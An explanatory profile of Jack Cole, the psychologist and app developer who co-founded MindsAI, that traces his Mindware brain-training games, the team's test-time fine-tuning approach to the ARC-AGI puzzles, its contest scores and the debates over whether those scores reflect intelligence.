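# Jack Cole: from clinical psychology and app development to MindsAI

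## Who is Jack Cole, and what did he do before machine learning?

Jack Cole is a clinical psychologist and app developer who became a machine-learning researcher. He became known in AI through MindsAI, the team he founded with Mohamed Osman to work on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) report that an early version of their method won the 2023 ARCathon, then the yearly contest on these puzzles, and that the final version scored 58% on the hidden test puzzles, the highest score at the time. The method includes a short round of extra training on each test puzzle before the model answers it.

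In June 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed Cole, Osman and their collaborator Michael Hodel as the reigning winners. By mid-2025 MindsAI was the core research team of Tufa Labs, an AI lab in Zurich. The team came third in that year's contest, scoring 12.64% on a harder set of puzzles (ARC Prize, 2025). Before this, Cole worked in a private psychology practice and at Mindware Consulting, a small company that makes brain-training games.

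Jack Cole is a common name, but a few public accounts connect the psychologist with the ARC researcher. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Cole uses the account name "mindware", links to Mindware's website and hosts several models for ARC. The handle on that account, jcole75, closely matches the one Machine Learning Street Talk gave for its guest.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet (2019) introduced the first version of the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle, called a task, has a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver studies these pairs and then has to produce the output for a new input grid.

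Cole and Osman give an easy task as their example. In the outputs, each red pixel gains four yellow pixels at its corners, each blue pixel gains four orange pixels along its sides, and cyan and magenta pixels stay the same. The solver must work out these rules from three pairs of grids alone.

A grid is a rectangle of cells, each in one of ten colours, and a task usually comes with two to six demonstration pairs. The solver needs a function f that maps each input grid xⱼ to its output grid yⱼ, and then applies f to the test input. Three pairs are never enough to determine f. For example, a rule that gives red pixels yellow corners only in grids with fewer than ten red pixels could fit all three. People discard such rules without noticing them. Chollet therefore built the tasks on a short list of assumptions that he took to be close to innate in humans, such as the idea that a scene consists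 of distinct objects, so that people and machines could start with roughly the same knowledge.

A solver's grid must match the correct one in every cell, so a 20-by-20 answer with one wrong cell gets no credit. The ARC Prize, a competition that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in June 2024, allows two attempts at each test input, and only one has to be right. Two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%, so unreasonable puzzles don't explain the low machine scores of the early years.

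Official scores come from those hidden tasks, the private set. Chollet also released public tasks, but these have been online for years and may be in a model's training data. The two sets are easy to confuse. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts how Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared a 51% score with MindsAI's lower official one. Greenblatt had scored 51% on public tasks, and his method could not run on the private set because it needed internet access and more than the permitted 12 hours. Cole was among those who replied to Shlegeris.

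### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet designed ARC in response to what he saw as a flaw in how AI researchers measured progress. They compared programs with people at particular tasks, especially chess. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program, because its developers can write chess knowledge into it or have it practise on far more games than any human could play in a lifetime. Chollet argues that with enough built-in knowledge or data, experimenters can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the skill then reveals very little about the system's own ability to generalise.

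Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison must therefore account for what each system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), how far the test departs from that practice, and how wide a range of tasks the comparison covers. In an invented example, two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and each solve 80 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, but one practised on 50 puzzles and the other on 50 million. They rank equally by skill, but by Chollet's definition the program that practised on 50 is much more intelligent.

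*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, treats the demonstration pairs in an ARC task as the experience and the transformation rule as the skill, so each task is a small, self-contained learning problem.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the worry that a definition tied so closely to a test with one kind of puzzle ends up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The test's later history gives this objection some support. Reasoning models score close to the maximum on the first version, and Chollet and his colleagues have followed it with the harder ARC-AGI-2 and with ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. They would have had little reason to build the later versions if a high score on the first had been enough to establish general intelligence.

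### The psychology practice and Mindware Consulting

Most public information about Cole's earlier career comes from two short, undated profiles he wrote for online forums. On OpenAI's developer forum, as jackcole, he describes himself as president of Mindware Consulting and says he splits his time between the app business and private practice as a clinical psychologist. On the forum of Numenta, a company that bases its AI research on neuroscience, as Jack_Cole, he gives much the same account and adds that the business also does consulting. Cole's public profiles do not give his degree, university or clinical specialism.

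Mindware Consulting makes brain-training games, puzzle games and self-help apps. (It is unrelated to IQMindware and Mindware Lab.) In the OpenAI profile, Cole says its apps have been downloaded over 30 million times across platforms and names Mind Games as the top app. His figure is believable, because the free Android version of Mind Games alone has had about 18.4 million installs since its release in May 2012, according to the game's page on AppGoblin, a site that tracks app-store data. AppGoblin estimates that the game now has about 1,900 active users a month. The company released a successor with more than 50 games in June 2026, according to AppGoblin's *Mind Games Evolved* page.

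Mind Games is a set of short exercises in memory, attention, language and arithmetic. It had 16 games when the Australian Council on Children and the Media reviewed it in *Mind Games* (2014), and later editions have two or three dozen. Several are recognisably derived from laboratory psychology tasks. The clearest case is the attention game, which Microsoft describes in its store listing for the Windows version as based on the flanker task. In a typical flanker task, participants see a row of arrows and report which way the middle one points. The arrows on either side sometimes point the same way and sometimes the opposite way. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the arrows disagree, and the size of this difference is a measure of how well they ignore distractions. In Cole's version, the player presses the button that matches the middle arrow and completes as many trials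 as possible in two minutes.

Other games resemble standard tests that their listings don't name. In Mental Flex, the player must sometimes ignore what a colour word means and respond to the colour of its letters, which is the main task in the Stroop test. In Memory Racer, the player decides whether each picture matches the one before it, a simple form of the "n-back" tasks that psychologists use to study working memory.

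The scoring borrows from psychology too. A raw score, say 46 correct arrows in two minutes, means little unless the player knows how other people do. Mindware Consulting explains on the App Store page for *Mind Games* that it uses some principles of standardized testing to convert scores to a standardized scale. Players enter a date of birth, as the Australian reviewers noted, and the app compares them with their own age group.

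The usual conversion takes the player's distance from the group average and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. On the scale most IQ tests use, where the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, the formula is:

standard score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group average) ÷ standard deviation

To illustrate with invented numbers and a scale that Mind Games may not use, suppose people in their twenties average 40 correct arrows, with a standard deviation of 8. A 25-year-old who gets 46 is 0.75 standard deviations above the average and receives a standard score of about 111. If scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than roughly 77% of scores in the age group. Now suppose people in their seventies average 32, with a standard deviation of 7. A 72-year-old who also gets 46 is two standard deviations above the average and receives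 a standard score of 130, which is higher than about 98% of scores in that group. Because every game can use the same scale, a player can also compare an arithmetic score with a score for remembering faces, which isn't possible with raw counts.

Mindware appears to have taken measurement seriously. After a user complained in a review that the games were not valid tests, the company's developer replied in August 2024. Writing in the first person, the developer said that statistical analyses gave some evidence of the games' reliability, meaning roughly that a player who repeats a game gets a similar score. The developer had also used factor analysis, a technique for finding which scores tend to rise and fall together, to examine how the games relate to one another. The reply, which appears in MyTopDeals' copy of the Google Play page for the paid version, gives no figures, so an outsider can't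 judge how good the evidence is.

Reliable scores would not show that playing the games benefits anyone. Mindware calls Mind Games "brain challenging entertainment" on the App Store and states that no research has yet tested whether the app has cognitive benefits. For the paid Android version, which adds mindfulness exercises, the company cites earlier research suggesting that mindfulness may help some people with focus and working memory, but repeats that nobody has studied this app.

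The disclaimer deserves more weight than the enthusiastic user reviews, some of which credit the app with better memory or quicker thinking. Anyone who plays the arrow game every day will probably get better at it, and the app's progress graph will rise. Only a controlled study could show whether the player also becomes more attentive at work or behind the wheel. Chollet's complaint about chess programs is similar, since a lot of practice at one task produces a high score that may be little evidence of ability at anything else.

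### Why Cole turned to AI

Cole has given his reasons only briefly. In the Numenta profile he writes that he is interested in understanding both the human mind and artificial intelligence, and that "both can inform us about the other." In the OpenAI profile he says he hopes to contribute to progress towards AGI through evaluation (which he glosses as "testing for intelligence"), training algorithms or theory. His Hugging Face account lists his interests as language models, fine-tuning and AGI. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, became central to his work on ARC.

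Cole may also have considered clinical uses for language models. In *THE I/O INSTITUTE (research lab)*, a thread on the OpenAI forum, a member who wanted to combine AI with psychology invited him to take part "as a fellow psychologist". A reply that seems to be Cole's suggests that a system built on language models could help with mental health needs, starting with stress, sleeping difficulties and coping skills and leaving mental disorders aside. The exchange probably dates from around July 2021, about two years before the ARCathon win, because one post pays respects to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who died that month.

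ARC is close to the psychological side of these interests. Chollet drew on psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, and linked his distinction between skills and the ability to acquire them to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's theory of crystallized and fluid intelligence. Cole, a psychologist who had spent years turning cognitive tasks into games and scores, would have found much of this familiar. That may be part of what drew him to the puzzles, though he doesn't mention ARC in either forum profile.

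## How did Cole and Mohamed Osman build MindsAI into the leading ARC team?

When Cole and Osman started working on ARC, most of the best entries were hand-built search programs. They trained a neural network instead, and by 2024 it had the highest official score.

The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. It drew 913 teams and offered $20,000 in prizes, and the winner scored about 20% on the private set, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest version of the test. The winner, known as Icecuber, used brute-force search. *State of the art*, a set of research notes by a later competitor, quotes Icecuber's account of the program. It had 142 hand-written grid transformations and tried them in chains of up to four, looking for a chain that turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. There are about 400 million possible four-step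 chains, and a fifth step multiplies that number by 142, so the search soon becomes too slow. Icecuber said, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." Brute-force search nevertheless remained the dominant style for the next three years.

### The first ARC work and the 2023 ARCathon

The earliest joint work that Cole and Osman cite is *Dataset-induced meta-learning (and other tricks)*, a 2023 article for Lab42, the Swiss lab that ran the ARCathon. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. A model trained on a few kinds of puzzle can memorise the rule for each, but one trained on a huge variety has to work out the rule from the examples it is given. Lab42 also interviewed Cole about the approach, though the competitor complained in their notes that the interview contains "almost no details".

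Cole's Hugging Face account hosts three ARC models whose names suggest he built them on CodeT5, a family of language models for computer code. The smallest has 77 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The other two, judging by their names, have about 660 million each. The account also holds an ARC dataset of 72.3 million rows. Cole last updated all of these in November 2025, so they are poor evidence of what he was using in 2023.

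Cole and Osman don't explain in their 2025 paper how they met or divided the work. They thank the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that gives researchers free use of its AI chips. Even with this help, they had to limit their computing, so they trained the small and large versions of their model on only about 10% of their data. They report test results from the contest's less powerful hardware, a single P100 graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, with a two-hour time limit.

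Lab42 held ARCathons in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. Cole and Osman say they won first place in 2023 and cite Lab42's list of winners, but they don't give a score or say whether another team shared the place. The nearest official figure is the 33% that their team, by then called MindsAI, held on the private set when the ARC Prize opened in June 2024.

### Michael Hodel and the June 2024 interview

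Michael Hodel was already known for his work on ARC when he joined the team. He had taken part in the ARCathons and written a widely used library of about 160 small functions for manipulating ARC grids. He used the library to build RE-ARC, a set of programs that can each generate at least 10,000 new examples of one of the 400 public training tasks. Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed the three men in June 2024 and introduced Hodel as a collaborator of Cole and Osman. A month later the ARC Prize organisers listed him as a member of MindsAI, and Cole and Osman credit him with a significant part in the team's success that year.

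According to the competitor's notes on the interview, a model trained only on RE-ARC data would get about 1% on the test set, but the same model would get 23% with the team's extra round of training on each test puzzle. Hodel's generators supplied plenty of practice material, but it was of little use without the technique Cole and Osman had developed.

At the time of the interview, MindsAI scored 33% on the private set and 54% on the public evaluation set of 400 published tasks. The team thought further improvements could raise its private score above 50%. The podcast also discussed a new result that seemed to have already reached that level.

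### Why Greenblatt's 50% was not comparable

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had just reported 50% using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading public model. His method, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), involved no extra training. He showed GPT-4o each task as images and text and had it write about 5,000 Python programs per task, each meant to carry out the hidden rule. His system took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It then kept the programs that got every demonstration pair right and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. The project took him about six days and cost around $40,000.

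Greenblatt compared his 50% with a previous best of 34% "on a similarly difficult dataset". The 34% came from the private set, whereas he had tested on only 100 public tasks and allowed three guesses per answer instead of the official two.

The choice of tasks mattered most. In a reply reproduced in the competitor's notes, Chollet said that scores on the private set generally run 10 to 20 points below scores on the public evaluation set. He gave two likely causes. Information about the public tasks can leak into a solver, through its training data or through developers who keep adjusting their methods until the public score improves. The public set also seems to contain more easy tasks, which Chollet said was unintentional. He added that the best single method already scored 54% on public tasks (this was MindsAI's score) and a combination of methods scored about 60%.

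| | Public evaluation tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI, June 2024 | 54% | 33% (private set) |
| Greenblatt, first report | 50% (100 tasks, three guesses) | no score |
| Greenblatt, on ARC Prize's public leaderboard | 42% | 43% (semi-private set) |

So the method that Greenblatt appeared to have beaten by 16 points had scored slightly higher than his on the public tasks. He accepted this and wrote that he would not have claimed the record if he had known about the earlier public score.

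The bottom row of the table comes from a second leaderboard that the organisers opened in late June. It allowed internet access and far more computing power. According to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024), it offered no prizes and used a new hidden set of tasks, called semi-private, to catch programs that had stored the public answers. Greenblatt's method did about as well on these hidden tasks as on the public ones, whereas MindsAI's score had dropped by 21 points between the public and private sets. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, guessed that other teams' methods were more closely fitted to the public tasks.

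That may well be part of it, but the figures aren't enough to be sure. MindsAI had no score on the semi-private set at that point, and Greenblatt had none on the private set. The organisers later said the sets may not be equally hard, so the scores on these two hidden sets are difficult to compare.

The competitor who kept the notes considered Greenblatt's result more impressive than MindsAI's, because GPT-4o had received no special training for ARC.

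### ARC Prize 2024

MindsAI kept improving once the new contest began. The record on the private set reached 39% by 21 June, according to ARC Prize's list of announcements. That score was probably MindsAI's too, since Shlegeris described the team as the leader on Kaggle about a week later. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* reported that MindsAI reached 41% in mid-July, becoming the first team to pass 40%. Five weeks into the contest, only six teams had beaten the ready-made solutions that the organisers offered as starting points.

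At the end of August the organisers announced a 13% increase in the record. If the increase was from MindsAI's 41%, the new record was about 46%.

The contest closed on 10 November, after 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%. The ARChitects, a team that included Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, scored 53.5%, and no other team scored above 40%. No team came close to the 85% needed for the Grand Prize.

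The private set has only 100 tasks, so MindsAI led the ARChitects by about two puzzles, which is too few to show that one method was better. Both teams had also arrived at much the same idea. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Daniel Franzen & Jan Disselhoff* (2025), the ARChitects describe training their model on each test puzzle before it answers, as MindsAI did.

The lead over everyone else is much harder to attribute to luck. MindsAI's score also compared well with those on the second leaderboard, where entrants had roughly 1,000 times the computing budget. The best result there was 53.6%, by Jeremy Berman, whose system had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per task and kept refining the most successful ones. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 14% without such help. The two leaderboards used different hidden tasks, so the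 comparison is only rough.

The scores deserve more caution as a measure of intelligence. When it announced the results, ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that the private set had not changed since 2019, and that after roughly 10,000 submissions there was some risk that teams had adapted to it. The organisers also found that the teams in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, all by some form of brute-force search. That total is not far below what MindsAI solved alone in 2024, although no single 2020 entry came close to it.

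### Why the top team won no prize

The ARChitects won first place and its $25,000 prize. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), only teams that published their solutions by 24 November could win a prize or appear on the final leaderboard. MindsAI chose not to publish, so it was ineligible for both.

Osman later said in a podcast interview that $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the team's full pipeline. The organisers had promised to run the contest every year until someone beat the test, so publishing would have given MindsAI's best work to every rival. ARC Prize conceded that its incentives did not suit teams like MindsAI, which it named as the example, and said it would redesign its leaderboards for 2025.

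However, MindsAI had not kept the underlying idea secret. ARC Prize gave its two main paper awards, worth $50,000 and $20,000, to research groups that also used training at test time. Cole and Osman say both groups built on the approach they had described in their 2023 article and the June 2024 interview. Both papers also contributed a good deal of their own. The first, for instance, compared writing a program for each task with predicting the output grid directly, and found that the two approaches tend to solve different tasks.

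Keeping the code private also reduced MindsAI's recognition. *ARC-AGI-3* gives 53.5%, the ARChitects' result, as the score that test-time training reached in 2024 and omits MindsAI's higher score. Outsiders could download and rerun the winning entries, but not MindsAI's.

### 55.5% or 58%?

Cole and Osman cite the ARC Prize website for their 58%, but the organisers' announcement of the 2024 results has 55.5%.

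The difference between 55.5% and 58% is two or three puzzles on a set of 100 tasks, and MindsAI comes first with either score. Cole and Osman attribute the 58% to a version with "more optimizations and extended ARC training", so it may come from a run after the contest closed. But they also write that their method achieved the highest score during the Kaggle competition, without separating that result from the 58%, and they don't mention the 55.5%. The 55.5% is the better figure for comparing MindsAI with other entrants, because the organisers reported it alongside everyone else's score from the same contest.

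## How does the MindsAI method work, and does it count as intelligence?

MindsAI kept its 2024 code private, but Cole and Osman explained the main ideas in their June 2025 paper. They argue that ARC tasks are closer to perception than to calculation. Even a few basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, combine into a nearly infinite number of rules, too many for a program to search efficiently. Neural networks have done best on problems like this, such as recognising images and understanding language.

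Deep learning needs a network and an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Developers normally run the optimizer during training and then freeze the network, so it has to solve unfamiliar puzzles with what it has already learned. Cole and Osman argue that the optimizer should also run while the network is solving a puzzle, so their system keeps learning during the test.

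### How the model reads a puzzle

The model is LongT5, a language model designed for long texts. Each grid becomes a string of digits, one per cell, with a space between rows. The model receives all the demonstration pairs and the test input as one piece of text and writes the output grid in the same format.

Processing all the demonstration pairs and the test input together helps the model relate them to each other. Suppose a rule mirrors red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically, and the test input contains both colours. A system that summarises each demonstration pair separately and averages the summaries can easily lose the link between colour and direction.

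LongT5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. In the encoder, every part of the text can influence how the model interprets every other part. Many language models have only a decoder and read from left to right, so they process an input grid before they have seen its output. Cole and Osman found that the encoder-decoder design did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size. They think two-way reading is the main reason, but they couldn't run the experiments to confirm it.

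Cole and Osman also chose to have the model write the output grid directly instead of writing a program to produce it. Melanie Mitchell, writing in 2024 before the paper came out, understood that the model wrote programs (in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*). Cole and Osman did try programs, but they performed worse in early trials. They point out that people usually find it easier to solve one of these puzzles than to write a program that solves it. The drawback is that a solver can test a program on the demonstration pairs but can't check a finished grid that way.

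### Training before the test

Before giving the model any test puzzles, Cole and Osman trained it on a large mixture of data. Much of it was synthetic ARC-style tasks, which programs made by combining simple grid operations. Training the model both to name the operations and to produce the output grid worked better than training it on either alone. Other tasks involved repairing damaged symmetrical patterns, counting, or applying one of 100 operations to strings of text.

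The mixture also included ordinary language and computer code, and code helped more. Cole and Osman's explanation is that continuing a sentence from the middle of a paragraph is fairly easy, whereas continuing a program requires keeping track of its variables.

Cole and Osman also learned to avoid ambiguous puzzles. If the demonstrations fit more than one rule, the model can only get the right answer by learning patterns specific to the program that made the puzzle. It then wrongly applies those patterns to new puzzles. They therefore put more information in the demonstrations than a solver should need.

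### Test-time fine-tuning

Cole and Osman use the term test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) for the extra training on each test puzzle. The system trains on the puzzle's demonstration pairs, which include their outputs, because the correct output for the test input is hidden.

For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, the system can hide C's output and make a smaller puzzle with A and B as the demonstrations and C as the test. The model predicts C's output, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the correct grid more likely. The system can do the same with A or B as the test.

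Three small puzzles are too few for useful training, so the system makes variations:

- There are 3 choices of which pair to hide.
- The remaining 2 pairs can appear in 2 orders.
- The whole puzzle can appear in 8 orientations: four rotations, each with or without a reflection.

That makes 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 versions. The system also shuffles the colours. If the puzzle uses four of the ten available colours, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to recolour it, which brings the total to 241,920. Some of these will be identical if the grids are symmetrical. The system has time for only a small fraction of them, since two hours for 100 puzzles averages 72 seconds each.

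Each change applies to every grid in the puzzle, so the rule stays consistent. If objects fall downwards in the original, they might fall to the left in every grid of a rotated version. This discourages the model from relying on a particular colour or direction, but the variations contain no more evidence about the rule than the three original pairs.

Cole and Osman give an example of how the extra training can help. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour of the line that doesn't cross any other. A solver might at first think it is the colour of the thinnest line, because that fits the first few examples. When the system hides a pair that doesn't fit that rule, the model gets it wrong and the optimizer adjusts it away from the rule. They call this "reframing". If the right line were the thinnest in every pair, no amount of training on those pairs would reveal the mistake.

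They suggest that TTFT also improves accuracy in a more mundane way. A model may have found the right rule but still get a pixel or two wrong, which scores nothing. Fine-tuning on the same puzzle makes such errors less likely.

### Voting on the answer

After fine-tuning, the system uses AIRV (Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote). It makes rotated and reflected copies of the puzzle, has the model solve each copy, returns the answers to the original orientation and picks the most common one.

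Suppose eight copies produce these answers, once the system has turned them back:

| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| Grid P | 3 |
| Grid Q | 2 |
| Three other grids | 1 each |

P wins, and Q could serve as the second of the two permitted attempts. If P is correct, the model has solved the puzzle despite getting five of the eight copies wrong. The method works because only one grid is correct and many are wrong, so the model's mistakes tend to differ from one another. It doesn't help when the model misreads the puzzle the same way in every orientation.

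The model also uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers while it writes a grid. Without this, one early wrong cell could spoil the rest of the grid.

### How much each part helped

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the private set. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Share of training data | No test-time method | AIRV only | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
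| Small | about 10% | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base | all | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large | about 10% | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The paper describes the base model's gains as 260% from AIRV and a further 300% from TTFT, but these figures are ratios of the new score to the old one. AIRV raised the score from 5% to 13%, an increase of 160%, and adding TTFT raised it to 39%, a further increase of 200%. There is no result for TTFT without AIRV, so it isn't clear how well the extra training would have worked without the vote.

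The effects of model size and training data are harder to separate. The large model beat the small one in every test after seeing the same share of the data, so size helped. But the base model differs from both in size and training. It did worse than the large model without TTFT and much better with it. Cole and Osman conclude that a lot of earlier training makes TTFT more effective. They considered whether the large model gained less because it was too slow to fine-tune, but the small model also gained much less than the base model. Their argument is reasonable, though training a base model on 10% of the data would have tested it more directly.

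A later set of models on Hugging Face, *arc tiny transformer models*, better separates the effects of size and training when no test-time methods are used. A 50-million-parameter model's score on the public evaluation tasks rose from 0.75% to 9% as its training grew from 100 million to 3 billion tokens (small units of text or data). After training on about 3.4 billion tokens each, a 7-million-parameter model scored 4.4% and a 50-million-parameter model scored 8.5%. So both size and training mattered. Test-time training and a vote among 128 candidate answers then raised the 9% model's score to 47.75%, so the large jump that Cole and Osman found was not unique to their system.

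None of this fully explains MindsAI's best score, because Cole and Osman don't break down the 19-point difference between the 39% in the table and the 58% version.

### Was MindsAI first?

Cole and Osman say they were the first to show that deep learning could work well on ARC, and the first to succeed by running the optimizer during the test. They don't claim to have invented test-time training, and they cite *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which had already used it for image recognition. That method makes a training problem from a single unlabelled test image and updates the model before it classifies the image. It improved results on images that differed from the training data, such as corrupted ones.

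The idea is in one way easier to apply to ARC, because each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. MindsAI's contribution was to turn those examples into training puzzles and show that this worked on hidden tasks.

The better-known paper on the subject is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT. ARC Prize reports that their method made a model about six times as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning did. They reached 53% on the public evaluation set with an 8-billion-parameter model. A joint entry with a team at Cornell, trained on 400,000 synthetic tasks, scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

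The dates support Cole and Osman's claim that they used test-time training on ARC before the MIT paper. That paper appeared in November 2024, five months after François Chollet described test-time fine-tuning as Cole's method in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. But the MIT paper gave other researchers a detailed account of test-time training on ARC months before Cole and Osman published theirs.

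### Skill or intelligence?

In the same interview, Chollet criticised Cole's approach because the model needed training on millions of generated ARC tasks. He said a five-year-old who had never seen such a puzzle would do much better with only a basic understanding of things like objects and counting. But he was fascinated by the test-time fine-tuning, which he said was working "extremely well". It addressed what he considered one of the main limitations of language models, their inability to learn on the fly.

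Pfister and Jud (2025), who work at Lab42, the ARCathon's organiser, are more critical in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. Like Chollet, they distinguish intelligence from skill, and they see heavy training on generated ARC tasks as a sign that a system relies on skill. They don't name MindsAI, but their description fits it. They also complain that the contest limits computing power during the test but doesn't account for how much was used in training.

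Pfister and Jud also object to the puzzles themselves. In many real problems, the hardest part is working out how to represent the situation. They argue that this is already done for the solver in ARC, so it only has to find the right combination of a small set of operations. Cole and Osman, by contrast, treat finding the right framing as the central difficulty. The two pairs seem to be talking about different kinds of framing. A solver knows in advance that it is looking for a rule about grids, but it still has to work out whether a line's thickness or its crossings matter.

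Cole and Osman answer the complaint about training by arguing that it teaches the model how to approach a puzzle, rather than just letting it memorise solutions. The model learns to prefer simple rules, to check an idea against several examples, and even to recognise that each input belongs with an output. People bring these habits to the test without noticing, and programmers build them into search-based solvers by hand. A network without them would have to learn them during its brief time with each puzzle.

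Their more speculative explanation is that long training may move basic knowledge about ARC into the network's early layers, leaving more room for new features when TTFT begins. They draw on other research into how networks learn, but don't test the idea on their own model.

The reply is convincing about memorisation. After training, the base model solved only 5% of the private tasks on its own, so it had not just stored the answers. But Chollet's definition of intelligence takes practice into account however it helps, so a model that needs millions of puzzles to learn good habits is still a less efficient learner than a child who needs none.

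Cole, Osman and Hodel had debated whether their methods were true to the spirit of Chollet's measure in their June 2024 interview. They had some concerns but agreed that the approach was promising and could be adapted to similar problems. Mitchell was less sure that it would be very relevant to abstraction outside ARC. She worried that a large prize would encourage teams to focus on the score and neglect what the test was meant to measure.

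### Systems that train on far less

A later system, CompressARC (2025), solves about 20% of the public evaluation tasks without any pre-training. It starts with a fresh network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. MindsAI solved 54% of the same set, but CompressARC's result shows that a system can solve a fair number of puzzles without having practised on any others.

The independent researcher Mithil Vakde went further in March 2026. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It uses public puzzles and altered copies of them, but no synthetic tasks. The 67 cents covers both training and answering, whereas MindsAI's two-hour limit covered only the test.

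The 44% is on public tasks, so a score on the private set would probably be lower. But HRM, another small network, scored 32% on the hidden tasks of the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

Vakde's experiments give Cole and Osman some support. When Vakde trained the network on each puzzle separately, the score fell from 44% to 20%, so practice on other puzzles more than doubled it. Built-in knowledge also helped, since replacing the network's three-dimensional system of positions with a simple one-dimensional sequence cut the score to 24%. LongT5 doesn't have this built-in knowledge. It reads a grid as a line of digits, so in a grid ten cells wide it has to learn that the cell directly below another is eleven characters further on.

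Cole and Osman therefore seem to be right that a solver needs some prior knowledge, but it doesn't have to come from millions of synthetic puzzles. They call extensive ARC training indispensable for the best scores with TTFT, and these smaller systems don't disprove that, because none of them matches MindsAI's best results. But the smaller systems do suggest that much of that training added extra skill at ARC. The 26 points that the base model gained from a few moments of training on each new puzzle are better evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

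## What changed when MindsAI joined Tufa Labs?

By spring 2025, MindsAI had become part of Tufa Labs. The team kept its basic method and came third that year on a harder version of ARC, this time publishing its code. Tufa Labs later won contests on ARC's newer interactive games, but Cole's only documented role in that work was as an adviser in 2025.

### The lab and the affiliation

Benjamin Crouzier founded Tufa Labs after working in quantitative finance, which uses mathematical models to trade. In a July 2025 job advertisement (HN Hiring, 2025), the lab's founder describes believing since about 2008 that AI research would be the most impactful technology to work on. After a few failed attempts to enter the field, the founder applied machine learning to finance and used that work to start a lab around mid-2024.

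Tufa Labs began by working on ARC. After OpenAI introduced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the lab turned to reasoning with language models, "self-improving loops" and the effects of scale. ARC Prize counted the small lab's work among at least eight efforts to solve ARC in 2024 by organisations with more than $1 million in funding.

The date of MindsAI's move is unclear. A podcast from around spring 2025 introduced Osman as a member of the Zurich lab, and its chapter list refers to the move as an acquisition, but the price and conditions don't appear to be public. In their June 2025 paper, Cole and Osman give Tufa Labs email addresses and describe MindsAI as the lab's core research team. They mention Michael Hodel only as a member of the 2024 team, so he may not have moved with them.

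In the podcast, Osman described plans to study how well transformers, the networks behind modern language models, combine familiar parts in new ways. The team also wanted to reach 85% on the first version of ARC, using more computing power and time than the contest allowed.

Cole's own duties at the lab are less clear, as is whether he still runs his psychology practice. The forum profiles that mention the practice may predate his work on ARC. Mindware Consulting was still releasing games in June 2026, but we can't tell from that how much of the work Cole still did himself.

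### Third place in 2025

ARC Prize 2025 used ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the coloured grids and two attempts of the first version but has more complex rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each task. The contest ran from March to November 2025 and drew 1,455 teams. The best final score was 24.03%, less than half the 55.5% that MindsAI scored on the first version a year earlier.

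MindsAI scored 12.64% and won $5,000. Cole and Osman's paper also received one of eight honorable mentions, from a field of 90 papers.

The team published its code this time. The $5,000 prize is unlikely to have been the main reason, since a $25,000 prize had not persuaded the team to publish in 2024. The team may have had less to protect, because the ARChitects and the MIT group had already published detailed accounts of test-time training. Joining a funded lab may also have changed its priorities.

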